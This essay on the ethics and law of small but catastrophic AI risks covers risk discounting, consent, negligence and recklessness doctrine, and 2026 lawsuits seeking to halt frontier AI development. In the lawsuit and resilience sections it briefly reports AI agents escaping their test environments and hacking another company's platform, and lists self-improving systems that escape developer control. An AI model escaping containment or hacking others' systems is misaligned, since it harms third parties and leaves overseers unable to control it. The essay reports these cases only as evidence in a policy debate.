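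The obvious remedy is to add up the risks and compare the total with the cut-off. But then nobody can ignore a risk without first knowing about all the others, and ordinary people and regulators don't have that information. Anyone who did would no longer need a rule that saves them the trouble of considering small risks.

The same trouble arises within a single danger. The 2% in the test case might be made up of a thousand scenarios, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance. A sceptic could dismiss every one as too far-fetched, and so dismiss the whole 2%. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, tail discounting, which ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small probability at each end. If it ignores the worst 0.01%, most of a 2% chance of catastrophe still counts, however many scenarios it is divided into. But tail discounting is still timid, and Cibinel (2023) argues in *A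 dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise rule of this kind leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to cyclical preferences.

Stefánsson and Lundgren's second objection doesn't depend on adding risks up. In their example, a risk analyst has to choose between two paints, A and B, for a playground. The paints cost the same and are equally good, except that B can cause cancer in children with an extremely rare genetic condition.

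| | No affected child visits, wet summer | No affected child visits, dry summer | An affected child visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paint B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The numbers represent how good each result is, and the weather only fills out the example. Paint A is never worse than paint B and is sometimes better, so it "dominates" B. An analyst who ignores the third column must regard the paints as equally good. This is plainly a mistake, because choosing A would avoid the cancer without making any other result worse.

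### Abnormal rather than improbable

Smith thinks the difficulty lies in measuring small risks by their probability, and would instead measure them by how abnormal the outcome is. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A 20-minute bus ride that takes an hour needs one, such as a breakdown, while an opponent getting a better hand at poker may be unlucky but needs no explanation. Smith would allow people to ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough and to weigh the rest by their probabilities as usual.

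Smith's measure makes it harder to dismiss a risk by dividing it into smaller ones. Suppose the probability cut-off is 1 in 15,000, and a house has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing each of two kinds of asbestos. The owner may then ignore each kind but not asbestos in general, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. On Smith's measure, finding asbestos of some kind is as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two kinds, so the owner gets the same answer whether the kinds are considered separately or together.

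Stefánsson and Lundgren answered that Smith's version can still lead someone to choose the worse paint, and that abnormal outcomes may be likely, dangerous or cheap to prevent. Addison's disease, for example, is an abnormal condition that can kill but is inexpensive to treat. Extreme levels of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials give off, are more abnormal than slight ones, so Smith's rule might lead people to ignore the cases that would hurt them most.

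Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replies that what counts as abnormal depends on the evidence. Once a patient has symptoms of a disease, the absence of the disease would need more explanation. High radon in untested concrete needs no special explanation, but it would if the concrete had already passed thorough tests. Smith suggests breaking the tie between the paints by ordinary expected utility, which favours paint A. Smith accepts that the rule will sometimes mean ignoring an extreme disaster, and thinks this is right. For example, a shopper choosing between two routes needn't consider the slightly higher chance, on one of them, of hitting a diplomat's car and starting a nuclear war.

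The reply about evidence is convincing, but the tie-breaker works only when the options are otherwise equal. If paint A cost a penny more, Smith's rule would permit the analyst to save the penny and use paint B. The rule is also hard to apply to AI. A catastrophe would need explaining, but so might a century without one if AI systems kept growing more powerful and their safeguards remained imperfect. And because Smith's theory permits people to ignore abnormal risks but doesn't require it, a government could rationally either neglect such a risk or spend heavily on it.

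### Evidence too coarse for small numbers

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, defends a different reason for ignoring small probabilities, which is that people often don't know how small they are. A ruler marked only in centimetres can show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, a victim's evidence may show that a mugger is extremely unlikely to carry out a threat, but not whether the chance is one in a billion, one in a trillion or zero. Monton calls such probabilities "amorphous" and suggests treating them as zero.

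On this view, the cut-off needn't be arbitrary, because it depends on the quality of the evidence. The chance of 30 heads in a row is also about one in a billion, but anyone can calculate it exactly, so there is no reason to round it down to zero.

However, coarse evidence doesn't favour zero over any other number in the range. Rethink Priorities concedes this for cases where one mistake would be much worse than the other. If a cheap device might stop an asteroid, and the evidence puts its chance of working somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million, it is safer to assume the higher figure, which is again precautionary reasoning. Rounding down makes more sense when the unknowns point in both directions. For example, the device might also fall into the hands of terrorists, and nobody can say whether that tiny chance is larger than the tiny chance that it stops an asteroid.

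Only this version of the principle might apply to the 2% forecast itself, because someone could argue that the evidence about AI is too poor for us to distinguish 2% from zero. Evidence that poor is probably also too poor for us to distinguish 2% from 5%, so it gives no more support for relaxing than for doubling the effort.

### The whole risk and one person's share

The stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe are far above the usual cut-offs. A 0.5% chance is 50 times Buffon's figure, the 2% in the test case is 200 times, and Hubinger's 10% is 1,000 times. People may think these estimates are wrong, but the probabilities are too high to dismiss as Pascal's muggings.

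Measuring a risk over a shorter period makes it look smaller. The average person's minimum risk of 1 in 12,000 a year is just below Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000, and per day it is only 1 in 4.5 million. But a person who ignored the risk every year for being below the cut-off would end up ignoring a 1 in 500 chance of dying by 2050. Buffon's own example has the same flaw, since a man who faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within the year. It makes sense to measure a risk over the period that a decision affects, which is decades for decisions about how to develop AI.

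The chance that one person will make a difference is much smaller. Tarsney considers a published estimate, which is a guess, that $100 billion could lower the risk of human extinction from all causes by one percentage point. If every dollar did equal good, a $3,500 donation would lower the risk by about 1 in 3 billion. That would save nearly three lives in expectation, counting only people now alive, while the same sum spent on vitamin A for poor children would save about one. A donor who treats 1 in 3 billion as zero should fund vitamin A. Buffon's cut-off would support that choice, but Monton's cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion wouldn't, because the donor's chance is about 700,000 times larger.

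The answer also depends on what the donor discounts. Suppose a gift of this size has the same effect on the 2% risk in the test case. There are three possibilities:

| What would happen | Chance |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe whether or not the donor gives | Just under 2% |
| No catastrophe in either case | 98% |
| Catastrophe only if the donor doesn't give | About 1 in 3 billion |

A donor who ignores improbable outcomes still has to count the gift's effect. The chance of catastrophe is about 2% with or without the gift, which is too high to ignore, so the small difference the gift makes to that chance counts too. If the donor ignores improbable situations instead, they leave out the last row, and the gift becomes worthless. Tarsney points out that tail discounting works in the first way, so people who use it must still count a tiny reduction in a substantial risk. To avoid counting it, they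 have to ignore small differences in probability as well as small probabilities.

Tarsney proves that a general rule of ignoring small differences leads to circular preferences. Suppose someone will receive $1,000 whichever of 1,000 equally likely numbers is drawn. Before the draw, a dealer offers to add 50 cents to the prize for every number in exchange for taking $1,000 off the prize for number 1. A person who ignores 1 in 1,000 chances considers only the 50 cents and accepts. The dealer then makes the same offer for number 2, number 3 and so on. After 1,000 trades, every prize has gained $500 and lost $1,000, so the person is left with a certain $500 instead of the original $1,000.

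A large group can make the same mistake when each member ignores their own small chance of preventing a disaster. Rethink Priorities describes a case from the philosophers Richard Yetter Chappell and Petra Kosonen, in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people could each build a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has a one-in-a-billion chance of knocking the asteroid off course. Together the missiles have about a 63% chance of saving everyone, but if people ignore chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody will build one.

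This could happen with AI, even when governments rather than individual donors make the decisions. On the expected-loss reasoning, a $10 billion safety programme is worth its cost if it lowers the risk from 2% to 1.997%, which would prevent at least 24,000 expected deaths worldwide. That change is less than a third of Buffon's cut-off, so a government that applied the cut-off to its own effect on the risk would cancel the programme.

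One solution, which Kosonen examines under the name "collective difference-making", is for people to consider what everyone in their position could achieve together. This resolves the asteroid case, because a billion builders together have a good chance of success. In other cases it is less clear who belongs to the group. A donor to AI safety might be grouped with other such donors, with everyone who gives to charity, or with all taxpayers, and each group has a different combined effect. For a risk of 2%, it seems safest to apply any cut-off to the whole risk and then divide up the work of reducing it. Evidence that a programme works is also evidence that the average contribution to it does some good, even if nobody could detect the effect of a single contribution.

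If the work is divided, most people could leave the subject to specialists and pay for the work through taxes, without having to follow it or worry about it themselves. People whose own work adds to the danger have less excuse for ignoring it. If 10,000 such people together raised the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, each would add only 1 in a million on average, but that is at least 800 expected deaths per person.

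## Duties to the people put at risk

A small number of people do work that adds to the danger of an AI catastrophe, and hardly any of the billions they endanger have had a say in it. Expected-loss reasoning gives this no weight, since a death counts the same whether the victim chose the risk or someone else did. Many philosophers think it matters a great deal, and that adequate concern depends on who runs a risk, who gains from it and who agreed to it, as well as on its probability and size. Exposing other people to a chance of harm, which these philosophers call "risk imposition", can wrong them even if the harm never comes, as a drunk driver wrongs the pedestrians who get home safely.

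*Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) criticises weighing an activity's total risks against its total benefits. For example, a polluting industry in Sweden might bring economic benefits to the whole population that exceed its harm to health, while its neighbours bear all of that harm and receive only a small share of the money. Risk analysts who compare the totals would approve the industry without asking whether the people who gain are the people who lose.

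Many economists won't call a transfer from a rich person to a poor one an improvement if the rich person objects, because they don't let one person's gain cancel another's loss. Yet standard risk analysis does let gains cancel losses, so it allows the rich person to expose the poor one to fumes, against the poor person's will, if the profit is large enough.

Hansson would instead start from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions. Weightier considerations can override this right, but outside exceptional cases, the exposure must also be in the exposed person's own interest. Under this rule, an AI company would have to explain to a farmer in Bangladesh, for example, why the farmer should bear at least a 1 in 500 risk of dying by 2050. Shareholders' profits would not justify the risk, but better medicine might if it was likely to reach the farmer.

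Unlike the people who run the polluting industry, those who run AI companies would be in as much danger as everyone else. That suggests they sincerely think the gamble is worth taking. But it doesn't give them permission to take it for others, just as being in the car doesn't give a speeding driver permission to endanger the passengers.

A right against risk is hard to define. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) takes up Robert Nozick's question of how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. If every increase in risk is a violation, nobody may drive through a town. If only risks above some cut-off are violations, someone has to choose the cut-off, and theories of rights offer no way to do so. Even stealing a penny is a violation under these theories, so they set no minimum harm from which to derive a minimum probability. Hansson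 knows of no solution. Asking whether each exposed person gets a fair deal avoids part of the problem, because most people who bear the risk from other people's cars also benefit from living in a society with cars.

### Prospects beforehand or losses afterwards

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the standard statement of contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' objections one by one and don't add them up, so a million people's mild inconvenience can't outweigh one person's death.

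They disagree about how to apply this to risk. Some judge an objection by a person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed (the *ex ante* view). Others judge it by what the eventual victims lose (the *ex post* view), and discount it only for the chance that no one will be harmed.

An example from Hansson shows how much these can differ. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The one available repairman can stop the leak but would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying.

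| | Expected deaths | Highest risk to any one person | Chance that somebody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the repairman | 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| Release the gas | 10 | 0.1% | 99.995% |

The expected-loss rule requires sending the repairman. So does the ex post view, though narrowly, because a death is slightly more likely if the gas is released. The ex ante view requires releasing the gas, which would kill about ten people, because the repairman's objection is 900 times stronger than any neighbour's. Hansson claims only that a rational person may refuse to send the repairman, because doing so would be unfair and would infringe the repairman's rights.

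The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with a case about a million children who will die of a virus unless vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a limp. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection, so about 1,000 would die. A parent who cared only about their own child might well choose the second vaccine. The ex ante view permits using it, but the ex post view forbids it because death is a greater loss than a limp. The ex post view also seems to forbid air travel, because crashing planes sometimes kill people on the ground, who lose far more than any passenger would by staying at home.

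The ex ante view also has an ugly implication. It could justify a lottery that picks a few people for fatal medical experiments leading to cures for everyone else, because before the draw the scheme might improve everybody's chances of a long life. Frick answers that an action must be justifiable to each person at every stage, and that after the draw the people picked have an overwhelming objection. This is a good answer, but it makes the permissibility of an action depend heavily on whether anyone yet knows who the victims are. Hansson observes that societies spend far more on rescuing known people, such as trapped miners, than on preventing the same number of anonymous deaths, and that the difference is hard to defend.

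The disagreement matters less for AI than for pollution. The factory fumes in the earlier example would almost certainly kill somebody, though each neighbour faces little danger. An AI catastrophe would kill its victims together.

| | Each person's chance of dying | Chance that somebody dies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fumes that give each of a million neighbours a separate risk | 1 in 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 100,000 |
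| The test case, if the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 0.2% | 2% | 10 |
| The test case, if the catastrophe kills everyone | 2% | 2% | 1 |

If the danger is extinction, both kinds of contractualist have to justify the same 2% chance of death to each person. They still have to weigh that risk against what the person would lose if AI development stopped. Someone with a disease that AI might cure could object just as strongly to stopping.

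### Consent

The most natural justification for endangering people is that they agreed to it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and asks the family in the back seat, "Shall we try and jump it?" Jumping would save five minutes but would have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release the new model GPT-5. Altman had asked few, if any, of the world's eight billion people for permission to risk their lives.

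Häggström mentions two other differences between the cases. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI catastrophe, and the stakes are vastly greater. He thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the taxi driver has. He is right about permission, but his view is doubtful for the stakes, because AI's possible benefits are also much greater than five minutes saved.

But requiring everyone's consent would not work. If each person had a veto, Hansson writes, one neighbour could stop another from driving, the other could stop the first from heating a house with coal, and eventually nobody could do anything. Informed consent works in medicine because a patient who refuses an operation doesn't prevent anyone else from having it, whereas nobody can opt out of a risk that covers the whole planet. Häggström cites Hansson's view that a procedure that doesn't let individuals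 opt out shouldn't be called informed consent.

Some contract theorists rely on hypothetical consent, meaning what reasonable people would agree to if asked. Hansson objects that reasonable people follow different rules about risk. One would accept a 2% chance of disaster for a large enough average gain, while another would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, whatever the average. If the theorist assumes that everyone follows the same rule, that rule alone determines which risks are acceptable, so consent adds nothing.

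Häggström therefore gives up on individual consent and argues for collective consent through democratic elections. The argument doesn't depend entirely on the risk of extinction. Even if the companies' plans succeed, they are likely to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. Doing that without the public's agreement looks like an injustice to everyone. Proper consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. Häggström wrote that neither condition was met in August 2025.

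Voting is the most workable form of consent, but it is much weaker than a patient's consent to treatment. A majority can impose the risk on a minority that voted against it. Voters can normally correct a mistake at the next election, but not if the mistake causes extinction. Most of the leading AI companies are American, yet Americans are only about 4% of the people in danger. A vote in the United States could make development legitimate for Americans, but the other 96% would need some say too, perhaps through a treaty.

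### What the public would accept

Polls give some idea of what people would agree to, though they are a poor substitute for elections. The most relevant is an online poll of Americans that Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, in the week after Coxon's resignation. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported the results in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), without the number of respondents. Asked about the risk that AI destroys humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 46% large or moderate, and 15% small, while 7% said there was no risk.

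In the same poll, 43% said it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if safer systems required it, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. Forty-eight percent supported a pause in developing more advanced systems because they considered existing ones advanced enough, and 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits.

At least 15% of respondents thought the risk of extinction was moderate or greater but didn't support a pause, since 63% thought the risk was that high and only 48% supported a pause. Some of them may have thought a pause wouldn't work, while others may have been willing to take the risk.

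Other polls also suggest that the public is worried about AI but doesn't want to stop it altogether. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov polled in October 2025 thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported as its headline finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

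These results don't establish how much risk the public would accept. Respondents said how likely or worrying a disaster was, or chose between broad policies, but nobody asked them whether they would accept a specific probability of disaster. Someone who supports continued development because the risk seems to be one in a million hasn't agreed to a 2% risk. A useful survey would describe the benefits, state the chance of catastrophe as 0.1% for some respondents and 2% or 10% for others, and show where support fell sharply.

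### How courts judge carelessness

Courts rarely ask whether the public agreed to a risk. They ask whether the person who created it took enough care. The best-known American test comes from a barge, the *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank while its attendant was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that the owner should have kept someone on board during working hours, and expressed the reasoning in algebra. If P is the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause and B the burden of preventing it, then failing to take the precaution is negligent when

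B < P × L

Suppose an unattended barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of breaking loose and doing $500,000 of damage, and an attendant would prevent this. The expected loss, P × L, is $500 a day. Leaving the barge unattended is therefore negligent if an attendant costs $200 a day, but not if one costs $600.

Hand's test turns expected-loss reasoning into a duty to particular people, who can sue anyone who breaches it. In the test case, at $10 million per life and the minimum death toll, the expected loss to Americans alone is $6.6 trillion. A company would fail Hand's test if it declined a $1 billion precaution that would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 3 in a million.

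The threat of damages would do little to enforce that duty. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and no company could pay for a catastrophe at the threshold. Such a catastrophe would kill 33 million Americans, a loss of $330 trillion, or more than ten times the country's annual output. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

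English judges have dealt more directly with risks that are foreseeable but small. In 1947 a batsman hit a cricket ball out of a ground in Manchester, and it struck Bessie Stone on the road outside. Balls had left the ground about six times in 30 years. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords decided that the club wasn't negligent, because a reasonable person may disregard a sufficiently small risk. Lord Reid added that if the risk had been substantial, the club should have stopped playing there, however difficult the risk was to prevent. Under Hand's formula, by contrast, a high enough burden of precaution always excuses the defendant.

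*The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* narrowed the permission to ignore small risks. In 1951 a ship's engineers carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged two other ships. The trial judge found that a fire had seemed possible only in very exceptional circumstances. In 1966 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, still held the ship's operators liable. Lord Reid said that a reasonable person neglects even a small risk only for a good reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it, and stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

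An AI company could hardly rely on *Bolton v Stone*, because the yearly chance of catastrophe in the test case is about 1 in 1,200 and English courts require more care when the possible injury is worse. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords held that a council should have given goggles to a mechanic with one good eye, because an accident could blind him completely. Under *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, even someone who puts the risk at a hundredth of the experts' figure would have no good reason to skip a precaution that costs almost nothing.

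### Stating the odds and going ahead

People are negligent if they should have recognised a danger but didn't, and reckless if they recognised it and went ahead. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which many states have drawn on, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and, in doing so, departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The Code makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death, even if nobody is hurt.

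Company leaders who say that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and who continue to build more powerful models, are aware of the risk. The risk also seems substantial. The Code sets no minimum percentage, but few people would hesitate to call it reckless to point a ten-chamber revolver with one bullet at a stranger and pull the trigger. Dividing the 10% equally among five companies would leave each with a 2% chance of killing everyone. The charge of recklessness fits these leaders better than it fits Hubinger, who gave such a figure but works on making AI safer.

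Spending heavily on safety clears the company of disregarding the risk only if its precautions reduce the danger to a justifiable level. A drunk driver who keeps to the slow lane has taken a precaution too, but is still reckless. If the 10% estimate already accounts for the company's safety work, then 10% is the risk that remains after those precautions.

So the charge depends on whether the risk is justifiable. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 10% chance of killing a patient who would otherwise die, but that patient has agreed to the operation and is the one who stands to gain.

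AI companies defend themselves differently, arguing that someone else would build the technology anyway and would be less careful. Suppose the total risk is 10% if a careful company takes part and 11% if it doesn't. If the company left, expected deaths would rise by about 80 million. Judged by results, it should stay, and it would be perverse to call it reckless for lowering the risk.

But the defence depends on a comparison nobody has measured. A careful company may speed up its rivals by competing with them, which could easily raise the risk by more than a percentage point, and its leaders have a financial interest in believing otherwise. Every company can also use the same defence. If each believes that the others would carry on without it, all of them continue and none accepts responsibility for the total risk.

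Courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that the harm would have happened anyway. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire started by a locomotive merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The court held the railway liable even though the other fire alone would have destroyed it. Matching the industry's usual standard isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them.

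A company that sincerely relies on the defence should want a rule that stops everyone at once, since that would remove its reason for continuing. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that some chief executives have supported a slowdown. If companies arrange one privately among themselves, they take legal risks. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers. But a company can ask a government to impose a slowdown, or pause on its own. OpenAI said in the autumn of 2026 that it had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier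 AI Development* (2026).

The defence could therefore excuse a company that is demonstrably safer than its likely replacement and is working openly for limits on everyone, including itself. Without evidence of both, proceeding despite a stated 10% risk of catastrophe is reckless in the ordinary sense of the word. A criminal court might not agree, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the company's own conduct created a substantial part of the risk, and a forecast is weak evidence of that.

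### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing more advanced AI models. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court order rather than damages, which avoids the usual requirement that someone be harmed before a negligence claim can be brought.

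Their case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AI that equals or greatly exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
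- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Swenson reports that the groups allege harm to people's health and to people's use of their own property, including computers. The groups say they have been harmed themselves because they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

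Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but in the meantime "there will be great companies created". They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

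These quotations are better evidence that the leaders knew of a danger than of how large it is. Altman's remark has no probability or date, and Amodei never defined "really, really badly". The complaint opens with more concrete incidents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI didn't discover it for days. A judge could find such break-ins a nuisance without estimating the chance of extinction, though they might justify a narrower order than a complete halt.

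Using warnings as evidence against the executives who issue them also gives executives a reason to stay silent. Silence could make recklessness harder to prove, since that depends on what a person knew. But executives could still be found negligent, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have known, and the danger is now widely publicised.

State governments have brought related cases against OpenAI. Florida sued in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight other states sued, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They asked for financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

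Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, Claims Journal reported. In the nonprofits' case, no defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

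## Putting likelier and nearer harms first

The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties for harm already done and an order against self-improving models that might do far more harm. Many critics of AI companies would deal with the existing harm first. They argue that attention, money and political effort are limited, so a speculative catastrophe shouldn't divert them from damage that is happening now or probably will soon. On this view, people can worry too much about a small chance of catastrophe even if they have estimated it correctly.

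Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, made this charge six days after Coxon resigned. By then the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had joined the calls for a slowdown. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines, and talk of extinction gave the companies a convenient way to avoid the subject. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that critics should challenge those terms rather than the probabilities. Executives may well profit from their warnings, but that doesn't make the warnings false.

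### Urgent as well as important

Lazar and colleagues have a better argument, because most of it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar and colleagues replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They thought most of the signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could predict. Existing systems were already doing harm, they argued, and governments could reduce it without waiting for that advance.

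They added that people using AI could do whatever damage a rogue AI might do, and would probably do it sooner. Rules aimed at rogue AI might also strengthen the companies that were asking for them. And a society that won't do the hard work of governing today's AI has little reason to think it could govern something more dangerous. This last point is the most persuasive because, if it is right, work on present harms helps society prepare for later ones rather than competing with work on them.

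According to the 2023 argument, anyone who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should also have been shutting down data centres. By the autumn of 2026 some insiders expected such a danger within the decade, and OpenAI had paused training its most capable models. The median expert still puts most of the danger after 2030, with a 0.3% chance of catastrophe by then and a 2% chance by 2050. But even a 0.3% chance means at least 2.4 million expected deaths in under five years, so part of the catastrophic risk is near-term.

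Likelihood alone isn't enough to decide which harms to address first. The experts give a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which is 31 times the chance they give the catastrophe. But such an event would have to kill about 26 million people on average to match the catastrophe's expected deaths. The case for starting with smaller harms has to be that we know better how to prevent them.

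### Resilience instead of restrictions

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply, has since developed the view with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, with people remaining in control. If so, they argue, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophe.

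Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger that an advanced AI system pursues the wrong aims "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. The example supports more concern than they seem to intend. A 2% chance was reason enough for astronomers to keep measuring, and if research could settle whether the AI danger is real, that research would be worth funding early. Part of the test case's 2% comes from people misusing AI, a danger they accept is real.

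They also argue that a badly behaved system would fail simple tests long before anyone trusted it with important work. This argument became weaker when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in July 2026.

But their policy advice doesn't depend on that argument. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power and expose thousands of applications to the flaws of a few models. Releasing models openly has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. Since Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust anyone's probabilities for these outcomes, they recommend resilience, which means preparing so that a shock is less likely to cause harm and any harm is less severe.

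For example, a terrorist who gets the design of a pathogen from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Suppliers who screen orders for synthetic DNA may stop the attack whether the design came from a model or a library. Narayanan and Kapoor also list early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. They expect all of these measures to help however AI develops. They put promoting open models and competition in a separate group because it would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

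Restrictions, by contrast, delay the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so governments would need ever harsher controls to keep those abilities scarce. When the first internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, people responded by improving software, fixing flaws faster and rewarding those who reported them, without restricting access to computers.

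Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that governments have neglected resilience because it requires many agencies and legislators to work together. These defences can't protect anyone until they are built, so a few months' delay is most valuable while that work is under way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that modest limits on access could give defenders that time.

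Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) raises a harsher objection. It calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI and dismisses other efforts at resilience as meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This is true of recovery, since nobody would be left to recover, but less convincing for prevention, because secure networks and DNA screening would obstruct a rogue AI as well as a terrorist. It is much harder to say whether they would hold against a system far more capable than its opponents, and the history of internet worms is little help because people wrote them.

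### Why worry is a poor guide

When attention is scarce, many people decide what deserves it by how worried they feel. But worry responds only weakly to the probability and size of a harm, which together determine the expected loss.

Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) describes how people who feel strongly about a danger focus on how bad it would be and neglect the odds. In one experiment, people demanded no more money to accept a certain painful but harmless electric shock than to accept a 1% chance of one. In another, people who had read a vivid account of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to remove a risk ten times larger. Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser write in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people may value removing a dreaded risk almost equally when the odds differ by a factor of 20 or more. Someone who reacted that way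 would find a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe about as frightening as the 2% chance in the test case.

Probability neglect supports putting likelier harms first, since it suggests that frightening but improbable dangers get too much concern. Sunstein's *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) makes this point about terrorism, which often worries people more than statistically larger everyday risks.

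Neglect of scale works the other way. The catastrophe in the test case would kill at least 16 million times as many people as an accident with 50 deaths, and nobody can feel 16 million times as much horror. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They found that people want to prevent human extinction but don't generally consider it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that almost wipes out humanity and allows it to recover. (That could be a considered view, since nearly everyone alive would die in either case.)

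Pointing out the scale of human extinction may not change people's priorities. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Some participants first answered a similar question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. The researchers hoped this comparison would lead them to set a lower bar for extinction and so give preventing it a higher priority. These participants did set a lower bar, but they didn't give prevention a higher priority.

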